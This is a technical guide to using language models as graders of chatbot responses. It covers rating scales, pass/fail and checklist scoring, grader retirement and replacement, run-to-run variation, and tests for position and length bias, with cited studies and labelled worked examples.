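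Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since a grader can give different scores to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured this variation separately. They reversed the scale so that 1 was the best score, converted the results back and compared them with a repeat of the original prompt. On SummEval, GPT-4o mini gave the same score 90% of the time when the prompt was repeated but only 65% of the time when the scale was reversed. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%, so reversing the scale had much less effect beyond ordinary variation.

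In six of the seven graders Kim and colleagues tested, all except GPT-5.4, reversal affected coherence or relevance most and consistency least. They didn't test fluency. They hypothesize that consistency may be more robust because the grader can check a summary against its article, whereas coherence calls for an overall judgment.

Averaging a normal and a reversed score usually brought small gains. GPT-5 mini's rank correlation with human ratings on SummEval, for example, rose from 0.364 to 0.382. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for the order of the levels, rotating them so that each score appears equally often in each position and then combining the results. With five levels, that takes at least five runs. For most purposes, keeping the prompt fixed is enough.

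### Pass or fail

A pass/fail score has one boundary instead of the four on a five-point scale, so people and graders have less to disagree about. It also matches many real decisions, such as whether to show a response to a customer. The next section covers Microsoft's comparison of how well people agree on the two kinds of score.

The boundary between pass and fail can still be unclear. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a second round of labelling on 50 items from a test collection, in which the pass/fail labels for factual accuracy agreed only moderately with the originals (kappa = 0.62). The disagreements were typically about responses that left something out, which one round counted as a factual error and the other didn't. A pass/fail rubric therefore has to specify whether an omission counts as a factual error.

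A simpler question doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Rao and Callison-Burch included yes/no criteria from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, and their three main language-model graders matched the human verdict between 70% and 80% of the time.

The main disadvantage of pass/fail scoring is that it loses detail. A barely acceptable response and an excellent one both pass, so small improvements are harder to detect. If quality follows a bell curve and half of the responses pass, detecting a small shift in average quality takes about 1.6 times as many responses as it would with an exact score. If 90% pass, it takes about 2.9 times as many. The disadvantage compared with a five-point score is smaller, because a five-point score also loses detail, especially when most responses get the same score.

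Using the probability of a "yes" as the score doesn't fully restore the detail. Girrbach and colleagues found that these probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. They were good for picking the better of two responses, but they correlated less well with human ratings on a five-point scale than ordinary scores did.

A developer can turn a five-point score into a pass or fail later, as Azure does, but can't do the reverse. That is a good reason to collect the five-point score when the eventual use is uncertain.

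### Checklists

A checklist replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones. For the swimming pool query, the items might be whether the response gives Saturday's opening time, whether that time is 8 o'clock and whether the response answers the question about booking. "We open at 8 on Saturday" scores two out of three, and the failed item shows that the response still needs to answer the booking question.

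In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied this to broad criteria such as fluency. They divided each criterion into parts (formatting, grammar, completeness and readability for fluency) and wrote yes/no questions about each. GPT-4o then added more specific questions and removed unsuitable ones. For example, it expanded on "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" with a separate question about the spelling of names. The finished SummEval checklists had about 25 questions per criterion, and the score was the share of "yes" answers.

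One study compared G-Eval with checklist scoring, which grades a response by the share of yes answers to a list of yes/no questions, on 12 grader models. With GPT-4o as the grader, using a checklist raised the average correlation with human ratings on SummEval from 0.32 to 0.50. With GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On a collection of conversations, one grader's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47 with the checklist. The comparison also somewhat favoured checklists, because G-Eval returned a single whole number without probability weighting, while the share of yes answers to 25 questions can take 26 values.

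Agreement between graders improved more. On SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha across all 12 graders rose from 0.09 to 0.48. The checklist figure appears to measure agreement on individual yes/no answers, which is easier to reach than agreement on a score from 1 to 5. But Lee and colleagues report a further test in which the answer format didn't explain the whole gain.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, got less encouraging results. They generated checklists in six ways and tested each with eight graders, for 48 combinations. They used the checklists only for responses on which a grader's repeated scores varied. This made a significant difference in 20 combinations when graders compared pairs of responses, but in none when they scored single responses from 1 to 5. No single way of generating checklists worked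 best for every grader and task. The single-response test could have missed a modest benefit, because it had only 250 responses and the human raters agreed poorly on them. The graders also chose a score after answering the checklist, whereas CheckEval calculates the score from the answers.

Checklists can also dilute a serious fault. In one of CheckEval's examples, two people are discussing a concert so bad that audience members sued, and the chatbot replies that it was "really cool". The reply passes seven of the eight naturalness questions, for a score of 0.88. The human raters gave it full marks for naturalness, so Lee and colleagues count this as a success. But a developer who wants sensible replies would care more about the failed question, on whether each sentence relates to the topic, than about the seven passes for grammar, tone and the like.

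Weights are one solution. *RubricRAG* (2026) scores HealthBench responses by having the grader judge each criterion in a separate call, then adding up the points for the criteria met. Some schemes also subtract points for errors, which, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), distinguishes a correct answer with a penalty from a wrong answer with partial credit. The pool's developer could give five points for the right opening time and three for the booking information, and subtract five for an invented facility. Choosing the weights also takes judgment, and any total can still hide a failure, so it is safer to grade essential requirements separately as pass or fail.

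Question-specific checklists take work to write, as with the 48,562 criteria that doctors wrote for HealthBench. *MARCA* (2026), a test of web search, also has a checklist for each question, and GPT-4.1 marks each requirement as met or not. Writing a checklist for each question is practical for a fixed set of test queries, but not for live traffic, where the queries aren't known in advance. Tools such as *AutoChecklist* (2026), an open-source library, can generate the checklists automatically, though someone still has to check that they cover the right things. General checklists like CheckEval's don't have to be written for each query, but they are less specific. They also work poorly for long responses, because a yes/no question can't record that only the first half is clear.

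### What an average hides

Suppose that two chatbots each answer 100 queries, and a grader scores the responses for relevance on Azure's scale.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses scoring 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Responses scoring 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Responses scoring 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Average score | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pass rate (threshold of 3) | 100% | 75% |

Chatbot A always gives a complete answer. Chatbot B adds useful insight in 75% of its answers, which score 5, and goes off-topic in the other 25%, which score 1. Its average score is (75 × 5 + 25 × 1) / 100 = 4.0. Most developers would prefer A for customer service, but B could be better for brainstorming, where a person reads several suggestions and discards the bad ones.

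The average is the same for A and B because it counts every step on the scale equally. There is no reason adding insight to a complete answer should be worth exactly as much as turning an off-topic answer into a wrong one. The median is worse here because it is higher for B (5) than for A (4), despite B's failures. The pass rate reveals those failures but would not change if all of A's responses improved to 5. The number of responses at each level would show both the failures and the improvement.

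### Matching the scale to the decision

A pass/fail scale is usually best for deciding whether to show or block a response, with a rubric that names the faults that matter. If the grader uses a five-point scale instead, responses that score near the threshold should be graded again or checked by a person, because a trivial change to the prompt could reverse the decision.

Pairwise comparison is more sensitive than separate scoring for choosing between two versions of a chatbot that are close in quality. If separate scores are necessary, a five-point scale with a description of each level and probability weighting is a better starting point than a 0–100 scale, which looks more precise than it is. A checklist is worth the extra work for finding out what to fix.

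Azure's whole numbers from 1 to 5 are adequate for tracking quality over time, as long as the prompt and the grader stay the same. Scores from a different scale can't simply be converted. Li, Zhao and colleagues rescaled each grader's scores to a common range and found an average intraclass correlation (ICC) across the three scales of 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for MT-Bench. Some of the difference is random variation, because the graders ran at temperature 1, but halving a score out of 10 still won't reliably give the score out of 5.

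A developer can test whether a new scale has too many levels by describing how each level differs from the next, with an example of each. If two people can't use the descriptions to sort a few real responses into adjacent levels, the developer should merge those levels.

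## Choosing the grader model and keeping its scores stable

A trend in Azure's scores is meaningful only if the same grader produced all of them, but providers keep retiring the models people use as graders. A developer choosing a grader therefore has to consider how long it will be available and how much its scores vary, as well as how good the scores are.

### Which models are still available

OpenAI shut down GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and the first version of GPT-4o in its API on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecation notice*. The remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to follow on 14 January 2027. Azure sells many of the same models but sets its own dates, which can be months earlier or later. The table compares OpenAI's current dates with those in Microsoft's calendar from June 2026.

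| Model | OpenAI's API | Azure, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (last version) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | 15 May 2027 |

Azure's government cloud has a separate retirement calendar, under which Microsoft keeps GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027. Developers should check the current dates for their own service and for any suggested replacement. In the June calendar, for example, GPT-4o mini was due to leave Azure on 1 October 2026, and its suggested replacement, GPT-4.1 mini, was due to leave 13 days later.

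Microsoft tuned its .NET prompts for GPT-4o, but in its May 2026 documentation it recommends GPT-5 mini as the best balance of performance and cost. OpenAI will shut GPT-5 mini down on 11 December and names GPT-6.1 Terra as its replacement. Microsoft already offers Terra in Foundry, the part of Azure that provides AI models. Terra is the obvious candidate, but there seems to be no published test of it with Azure's three prompts. Defaults in other tools need checking too. In May 2026, MLflow's *Supported Models* listed GPT-4o mini as the open-source toolkit's default grader outside the Databricks platform, and OpenAI will shut that model down in January.

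On Azure, the grader can also change without the developer doing anything. Microsoft normally keeps a model for 18 months and then upgrades most deployments of it automatically. On 31 March 2026, for example, it moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. The NoAutoUpgrade setting prevents automatic upgrades, but the deployment then stops working on the model's retirement date. That is better for a grader, because an error is easy to notice, while scores from a different model look normal.

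### Microsoft's reliability study

*Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, January 2026), a Microsoft blog post, reports the company's tests of some of its own evaluators. The tests used 600 synthetic conversations, with 3,378 turns in total, in which simulated users asked AI agents about places, distances and the weather. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, but different instructions made some excellent, some average and some bad. Some users asked clear questions and others asked vague ones.

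Five graders from the GPT-4 family scored each turn with four evaluators:

- Relevance: whether the response was on topic and useful.
- Intent resolution: whether the agent understood what the user wanted and provided it.
- Task adherence: whether the agent followed its instructions.
- Tool call accuracy: whether the agent called the right functions with the right inputs.

Seven human experts applied the same rubrics. The study didn't cover coherence or fluency.

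To test repeatability, Microsoft had each grader score one input 100 times for intent resolution, at temperature 0. None of the graders gave the same score every time. (The last two columns are calculated from the others.)

| Grader | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Average | Fails with a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 3.60 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 34 | 62 | 4.58 | 4 |
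| GPT-4.1 nano | 48 | 52 | 0 | 3.52 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 69 | 17 | 4.03 | 14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 90 | 10 | 4.10 | 0 |

The response passes in all 500 runs with Azure's default threshold of 3, but GPT-4.1 would fail it 40 times in 100 with the .NET threshold of 4.

This input was probably less stable than most, because the variances in the table average about 0.24, while the intent evaluator's average variance between runs was 0.091. A grader would have a variance of about 0.091 if it gave each response its usual score in 90% of runs and a neighbouring score in the other 10%.

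The human experts agreed with each other 60–70% of the time on the five-point scale and 89–93% of the time on pass or fail. kaiqi reports that the leading graders came close to this on relevance and tool call accuracy, but gives no figure for either. Readers therefore can't check the most encouraging result for Azure's relevance score. The result also may not apply to the .NET version, whose grader receives only the latest message and the response. The relevance grader in the study received the whole conversation, which it needs for follow-up questions such as "Will it be sunny there tomorrow?"

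The post says the graders fell short of the human experts on intent resolution, citing agreement of 58.7% on the five-point scale and 75.6% on pass or fail. A later table gives the same two numbers as agreement between graders, and puts agreement with people on pass or fail at 66.0%. If the table is right, the graders matched the experts less often on pass or fail than the earlier passage implies.

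Microsoft also revised the intent evaluator. Agreement with the experts rose from 66.0% to 75.7%, and the variance between runs fell from 0.091 to 0.061. Precision rose from 61.6% to 90.5%, but recall fell from 83.3% to 62.2%. The post doesn't define precision or recall. If they refer to passes, precision is the share of the grader's passes that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passed.

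Suppose 50 of 100 responses deserve to pass. The original evaluator would pass about 42 of those and 26 of the others. The revised one would pass about 31 and 3. It keeps more bad responses from customers but rejects far more good ones, and the overall pass rate drops from 68% to 34% even though the agent hasn't changed. If the terms refer to failures instead, the revised evaluator raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the bad responses.

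kaiqi concludes that evaluators with steadier scores also tend to agree better with people, so that teams may need fewer human labels. The figures in the post come from two versions of one evaluator, which is thin evidence for a general rule. There are counterexamples too. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

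All five graders in the study came from the same family as the model behind the agents, so self-preference may have affected the scores. The graders will also be gone from OpenAI's API by mid-January.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same score

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should in theory always produce the same output, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. In practice, the server calculates how likely each token is by adding up many rounded numbers, and the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose that a computer keeps only three significant digits:

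(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010

Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Some models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, and the other requests in the batch can affect which parts those are. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives batching and this routing as reasons that hosted models' outputs vary at temperature 0.

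These differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. If a grader's values for "3" and "4" are 12.000 and 12.001, a change of 0.002 in one of them can reverse the order. When the grader writes an analysis first, a near-tie early in that analysis can also send two runs towards different scores. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the model makes no random choices at temperature 0. Microsoft kept the seed the same in its study and still got different scores.

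A low temperature removes much of the variation in a grader's scores. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 points at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The averages of the five scores ranked the responses equally well at every temperature, so the choice of temperature matters most when each response is graded only once.

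### How much scores vary between runs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini repeat each judgment 50 times on 29 questions. When they scored single responses from 1 to 10 at temperature 1, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points, so a single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini.

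When GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini chose the better of two responses, about 14% of runs went against the grader's own majority choice. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The test was deliberately hard because both responses were good, with average scores above 9 out of 10. The order of the two responses also varied at random, so some of the reversals come from order effects. The reversals were concentrated in a minority of questions, and for half of all questions the reversal rate was at most 4% or 6%, depending on the grader.

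Fluency may be especially hard to score consistently. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight graders three times each on SummEval. All three had very low reliability across runs on fluency, although Qwen3 32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 were consistent on coherence. One likely reason is that nearly all SummEval summaries are fluent, so even small random changes in the scores sharply lower the reliability statistic.

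A more capable model isn't necessarily a more consistent grader. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, sampled five scores per response from GPT-3.5 and four small open models. GPT-3.5 was the strongest chatbot of the five, but Mistral 7B scored more consistently. Newer models aren't clearly more consistent either. On MT-Bench, *Reliability without Validity* reports an alpha across repeated runs of 0.955 for GPT-4.1, 0.932 for GPT-5.4 and 0.889 for GPT-5.4 mini. The small Qwen3 8B had the highest alpha of all, at 0.992.

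Averages over many responses are much steadier than single scores. In *ListQA* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers didn't get the same score every time, but each model's average moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is much smaller than the gaps between the three averages, which were about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.35. Averages over smaller samples are noisier. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 responses per task ten times. The uncertainty in the averages was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

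### How many runs are enough

If a single run has reliability r, the average of k runs has reliability

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times, and the ICC for a single run was 0.748. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937 for the average of five runs, which matches the value the paper reports. Yagubyan measured 0.58 for GPT-4o mini, so averaging three runs would give 0.81 and averaging five would give 0.87.

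Repeating the grading can also make scores slightly more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's graders decided whether an article supported a summary, a majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Turning off random sampling to make the graders deterministic lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is too small to worry about, although Haldar and Hockenmaier treat it as a drawback.

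Some responses never get a stable grade, even after many runs. Yagubyan found that, on average, 11 runs gave a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs, but even 50 runs weren't enough for the less stable half of the questions. If a grader passes a response 52% of the time, more runs will only confirm that its grades are almost evenly split, so a person should review the response instead.

More runs also don't correct a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Sunkavalli found that each grader's strictness on student essays hardly depended on temperature, and describes repetition as sharpening "a biased estimate". In Microsoft's table, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 4.58 and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.60 over 100 runs on the same response, so at least one of these averages must be wrong, even though both are precise.

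### Differences between graders and versions

Two graders can differ even in their majority choices. Yagubyan's two graders, both from OpenAI, had the same majority choice on 22 of 29 questions, for a kappa of 0.51.

A new version of the same model can change the scores just as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system that used Mistral Small to score proposals and kept the top 30%. Switching from version 3.1 to 3.2, with everything else unchanged, replaced 59% of the selected proposals. The newer version gave 93% of all proposals the same score, so the selection must have depended mostly on how the software broke ties.

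A newer grader is not necessarily stricter or more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 graders from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models on four datasets. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement.

The prompt should stay the same when the grader model changes, or the effects of the two changes can't be separated. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the structure of the prompt moved one grader's results by more than 5 percentage points, while changing the temperature moved another grader's by at most 0.6. The size and sometimes the direction of the prompt's effect varied between graders, so a prompt that works better with the old model may not do so with the new one.

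### Replacing a grader

The two models have to be compared while both are still running. Azure normally makes the replacement available about 90 days before the old model retires.

1. Save a fixed set of a few hundred queries and responses, including bad ones, from several versions of the chatbot.
2. Score the set twice with the old grader and twice with the new one, using the same prompt. If the new grader is a reasoning model, raise the output limit first.
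3. Look for missing scores, scores outside the scale and criteria on which every response gets the same score.
4. Compare the averages, the pass rates and the rankings of the chatbot versions.
5. Have people judge the responses whose verdict changed, without telling them which grader gave which verdict.
6. Start a new trend line with the new grader's scores.

In a made-up example, the fixed set has 200 responses, 50 from each of four versions of the swimming pool's chatbot, and the pass threshold for relevance is 4.

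| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Responses scoring 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Responses scoring 4 | 90 | 70 |
| Responses scoring 3 | 60 | 80 |
| Responses scoring 2 | 16 | 26 |
| Responses scoring 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average score | 3.63 | 3.38 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 45% |
| Average for version 1 | 3.30 | 3.06 |
| Average for version 2 | 3.56 | 3.30 |
| Average for version 3 | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| Average for version 4 | 3.86 | 3.56 |

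The average falls by only a quarter of a point, but the pass rate falls by 15 percentage points because many responses were close to the threshold. In all, 46 verdicts changed, 38 from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. When the old grader scored the set a second time, 13 verdicts changed, in nearly equal numbers each way. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the difference. With b changes in one direction and c in the other among n responses, the standard error of the change in the pass rate is

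√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(46 − 30² / 200) / 200 = 0.032

The 95% interval for the fall is therefore about 9 to 21 points.

The two graders rank versions 3 and 4 differently. With 50 responses each, the gaps of 0.06 and 0.04 points could easily be due to chance, so neither grader's scores show which of the two is better. Version 1 scores lowest with both graders, about half a point below version 3.

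The human judges' verdicts on the 46 changed cases can help show which grader is right. If the judges agree with the new grader on most of them, the old pass rate was too high. If they agree with the old one, the developer can revise the prompt, lower the threshold or try another model. Lowering the threshold just to get back to 60% would make the pass rate look unchanged, but different responses would be passing.

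The trend line has to restart because the old and new graders' scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose the chatbot's December pass rate was 66% with the old grader and its January pass rate is 58% with the new one. If the developer regrades December's saved responses with the new grader and gets 52%, the chatbot has probably improved, even though the reported pass rate fell. On a chart, the new line should start at 52% in December, with a visible break from the old one.

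The fixed set is still useful after the switch. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to distinguish a change in the system from a change in the grader. In one of its test cases, the grader is the same, but a new scoring prompt instructs it to choose the lower score whenever it is unsure between two. A developer can detect such a change by regrading some of the saved responses every week, because the responses are the same and any change in their scores must come from the grading.

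### A panel of smaller graders

Instead of one strong grader, a developer can average the scores of several cheaper ones. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small graders from different model families matched human raters better than one large grader did. How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If each grader's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two graders correlate at ρ, the error variance of the average of k graders is

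σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging the scores of five graders reduces the variance by 80% if their errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.6, five graders reduce it by only 32%, and no number of graders can reduce it by more than 40%. High correlations are plausible, because model graders tend to agree with each other more than with people. Yang and colleagues found that voting over repeated samples added little when the errors were correlated. Graders from different companies are a better choice than several sizes of one model, though even they may share a preference, such as for long responses.

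Using a panel of graders can reveal when one grader's results differ from the rest. In DeShong and colleagues' study, five graders assessed an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and one commercial grader flagged statements as invented that none of the other four did. This doesn't prove the flags were wrong, but a developer with only that grader would have had no reason to question them.

Panels of hosted models also need more maintenance, since each member has its own retirement date and every replacement can shift the average. A panel of Microsoft's five graders would have given the response in the 100-run table an average of 3.97, or 3.81 without GPT-4.1 mini. The developer has to repeat the comparison on the fixed set each time a member changes. Three graders also need three times as many calls as one, so it is worth checking first whether the panel agrees with people better than the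 best single grader does.

### Open-weight graders

The surest way to keep using the same grader is to choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A hosting service may still drop the model. Microsoft's June 2026 retirement calendar, for example, has Llama 3.1 405B leaving Azure on 13 June 2026, though it lists no retirement date for gpt-oss-120b in Azure's own catalogue. If a service does drop the model, the developer can move the same weights to another service or to their own hardware.

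Open-weight graders are now good enough to consider. The five graders of the dental hygiene coach included two that run on local hardware, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. On six of seven metrics, DeShong and colleagues couldn't distinguish these models' agreement with the commercial graders from the commercial graders' agreement with each other. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. No dental expert had graded the responses either, so the graders could all be wrong in the same way. Another open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, is close to the commercial models in repeatability, with an alpha of 0.947 on MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity*.

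Even when the developer keeps the same weights, some scores can change because different hardware, a new version of the software that runs the model or a compressed copy of the weights can alter the rounding. The developer should save the exact files and settings along with the prompt. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware and someone to maintain it, which is hard to justify for a few hundred responses a month.

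A cheaper arrangement is to grade everyday traffic with a hosted model and run an open-weight grader only on samples from each release. The open-weight grader stays the same when the hosted one changes, so the developer can use its scores to tell whether a sudden drop came from the chatbot or from the new hosted grader. Its scores don't have to be better than the hosted model's to be useful for this.

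## Biases in model graders and how to test for them

A grader is biased when its scores change because of something the criterion does not cover. For example, a grader is biased if it gives the swimming pool's chatbot a higher relevance score for stating the opening time twice. Giving a higher score because the answer adds the booking rules isn't bias, since Azure's relevance rubric covers completeness. Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove bias, just as it doesn't correct a grader that is too strict.

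A grader is biased if its scores depend on something the rubric doesn't count. Azure's fluency scale calls for complex sentences, so a grader that marks down plain ones is following its instructions, and a developer who doesn't want this has to change the rubric. Carry-over between criteria and the effect of the order of a rubric's levels, both discussed earlier, are also biases. To test for any bias, a developer changes one thing that shouldn't affect the scores, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the scores change.

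### The order of two answers

A grader that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. This bias doesn't affect Azure's relevance, coherence and fluency scores, because Azure's graders see only one response at a time. A custom prompt that scores several responses in one call can reintroduce the bias.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. Three graders then compared each pair in both orders. The rows for GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 don't quite add up to 100% because some of those two models' outputs had the wrong format.

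| Grader | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. Claude's bias was partly toward the name "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56.2% when Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants. They suspected that the remaining bias came from the training data or the way these models process text from left to right, but did not test either idea.

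*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) compares answers from two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT. With GPT-4 as the grader, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the grader, Vicuna won 2.5% when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. ChatGPT therefore strongly favoured the second answer, although GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had favoured the first in Zheng and colleagues' test. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the prompt and the answers as well as the model.

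Position bias varies widely among current graders. *Reliability without Validity* covers 21 of them on MT-Bench, with every pair graded in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose the first answer half the time. The share of first-answer choices differed from one half by 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.045 for GPT-4o, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. A newer model isn't always less biased. GPT-5.4, for example, was more biased than GPT-4o. Models of the same generation can differ too. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o mini's majority choice was the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1 mini's was the first on 17, a result an unbiased grader could easily produce by chance.

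Answer order can affect a grader's verdicts even when its measured position bias is near zero. If a grader picks whichever answer comes first in 20 pairs and whichever comes second in 20 others, the two effects cancel out, even though order decided the verdict on all 40 pairs. Developers testing for position bias should therefore grade about 100 pairs in both orders and count how often the verdict changes, as well as how often each position wins.

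The usual remedy for position bias is to grade every pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls and produces more ties. Randomizing the order adds no calls and is enough for comparing two chatbots over hundreds of queries, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three graded examples to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much, and they warn that a more consistent grader isn't necessarily more accurate.

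### Length

Longer answers are often more complete, so a grader could learn to treat length as a sign of quality. To test this, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases. GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%, or two of the 23, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%.

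Length can also distort rankings of chatbots. AlpacaEval is a test in which a grader compares each chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model, and developers could raise a chatbot's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois and colleagues, introduced a statistical correction for this. In simplified form, it fits the probability P that the grader prefers the chatbot's answer:

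log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × (difference in length) + c

Here a is the chatbot's quality relative to the baseline, b is the effect of length and c is the effect of the particular instruction. The corrected win rate is what the formula gives when the difference in length is zero. Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.8, c is zero and the chatbot's answers are 0.5 units longer on average. The formula gives a win rate of 62%, compared with 52% at equal length, so most of the chatbot's apparent lead came from length. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

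The correction needs many graded comparisons and adjusts averages, not individual scores. It can also remove credit that a chatbot deserves. If the chatbot's answers are longer because they include the booking rules, the formula can't distinguish this added information from padding.

Much of the recent evidence has the same problem. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, 2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote them and where they appeared in the list. Completeness was one of the criteria, so longer answers may have deserved some of that advantage. They also cite an experiment in which long medical responses kept high scores when paired with unrelated questions, which is much harder to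 justify.

*Reliability without Validity* reports almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 graders. A preference for length could still be masked if the longer answers in the collection were worse in other ways. Experiments that change only the length are more informative. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five graders favoured answers expanded with filler, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version. When the shorter answer was incomplete because it had been cut off, all five correctly chose the longer one at least 88% of the time.

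Those graders compared answers in pairs. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested single scores, which are closer to Azure's method. A model added a few explanatory or transitional phrases to 4,500 answers without changing their meaning, and Llama 3.1 8B's scores rose by an average of about 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The effect is small, but it comes from one small grader and light padding.

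### A padding test with numbers

A developer can measure how padding affects relevance scores by having a model restate some of the sentences in 50 real responses. "We open at 8 on Saturday" might become "We open at 8 on Saturday. This means that our opening time on Saturday is 8." A person checks that no padded version contains new information, such as a reason or an example, because Azure's rubric gives credit for relevant insight. The same grader scores the original and padded versions in separate calls, with the same prompt.

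In this made-up example, the pass threshold is 4.

| | Original | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Responses scoring 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Responses scoring 4 | 20 | 21 |
| Responses scoring 3 | 17 | 11 |
| Responses scoring 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Average score | 3.62 | 3.90 |
| Pass rate | 56% | 70% |

Each response has two scores, so the calculation uses the change in each pair. One response rose by two points, 15 rose by one, 31 stayed the same and three fell by one. The average change is (2 + 15 − 3) / 50 = 0.28 points, and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.61. The 95% interval is

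0.28 ± 2.01 × 0.61 / √50 = 0.28 ± 0.17

or about 0.11 to 0.45 points. The interval excludes zero, so padding raised the scores. Azure's rubric reserves a 4 for responses with nothing extraneous, so a grader that followed it would have left the scores unchanged or lowered them.

Given this result, if a new version of the chatbot writes much longer answers and its relevance score rises by 0.2 points, length alone could explain the improvement. If the interval had been −0.05 to 0.08, the developer could rule out a large effect for this kind of padding, but not for every kind.

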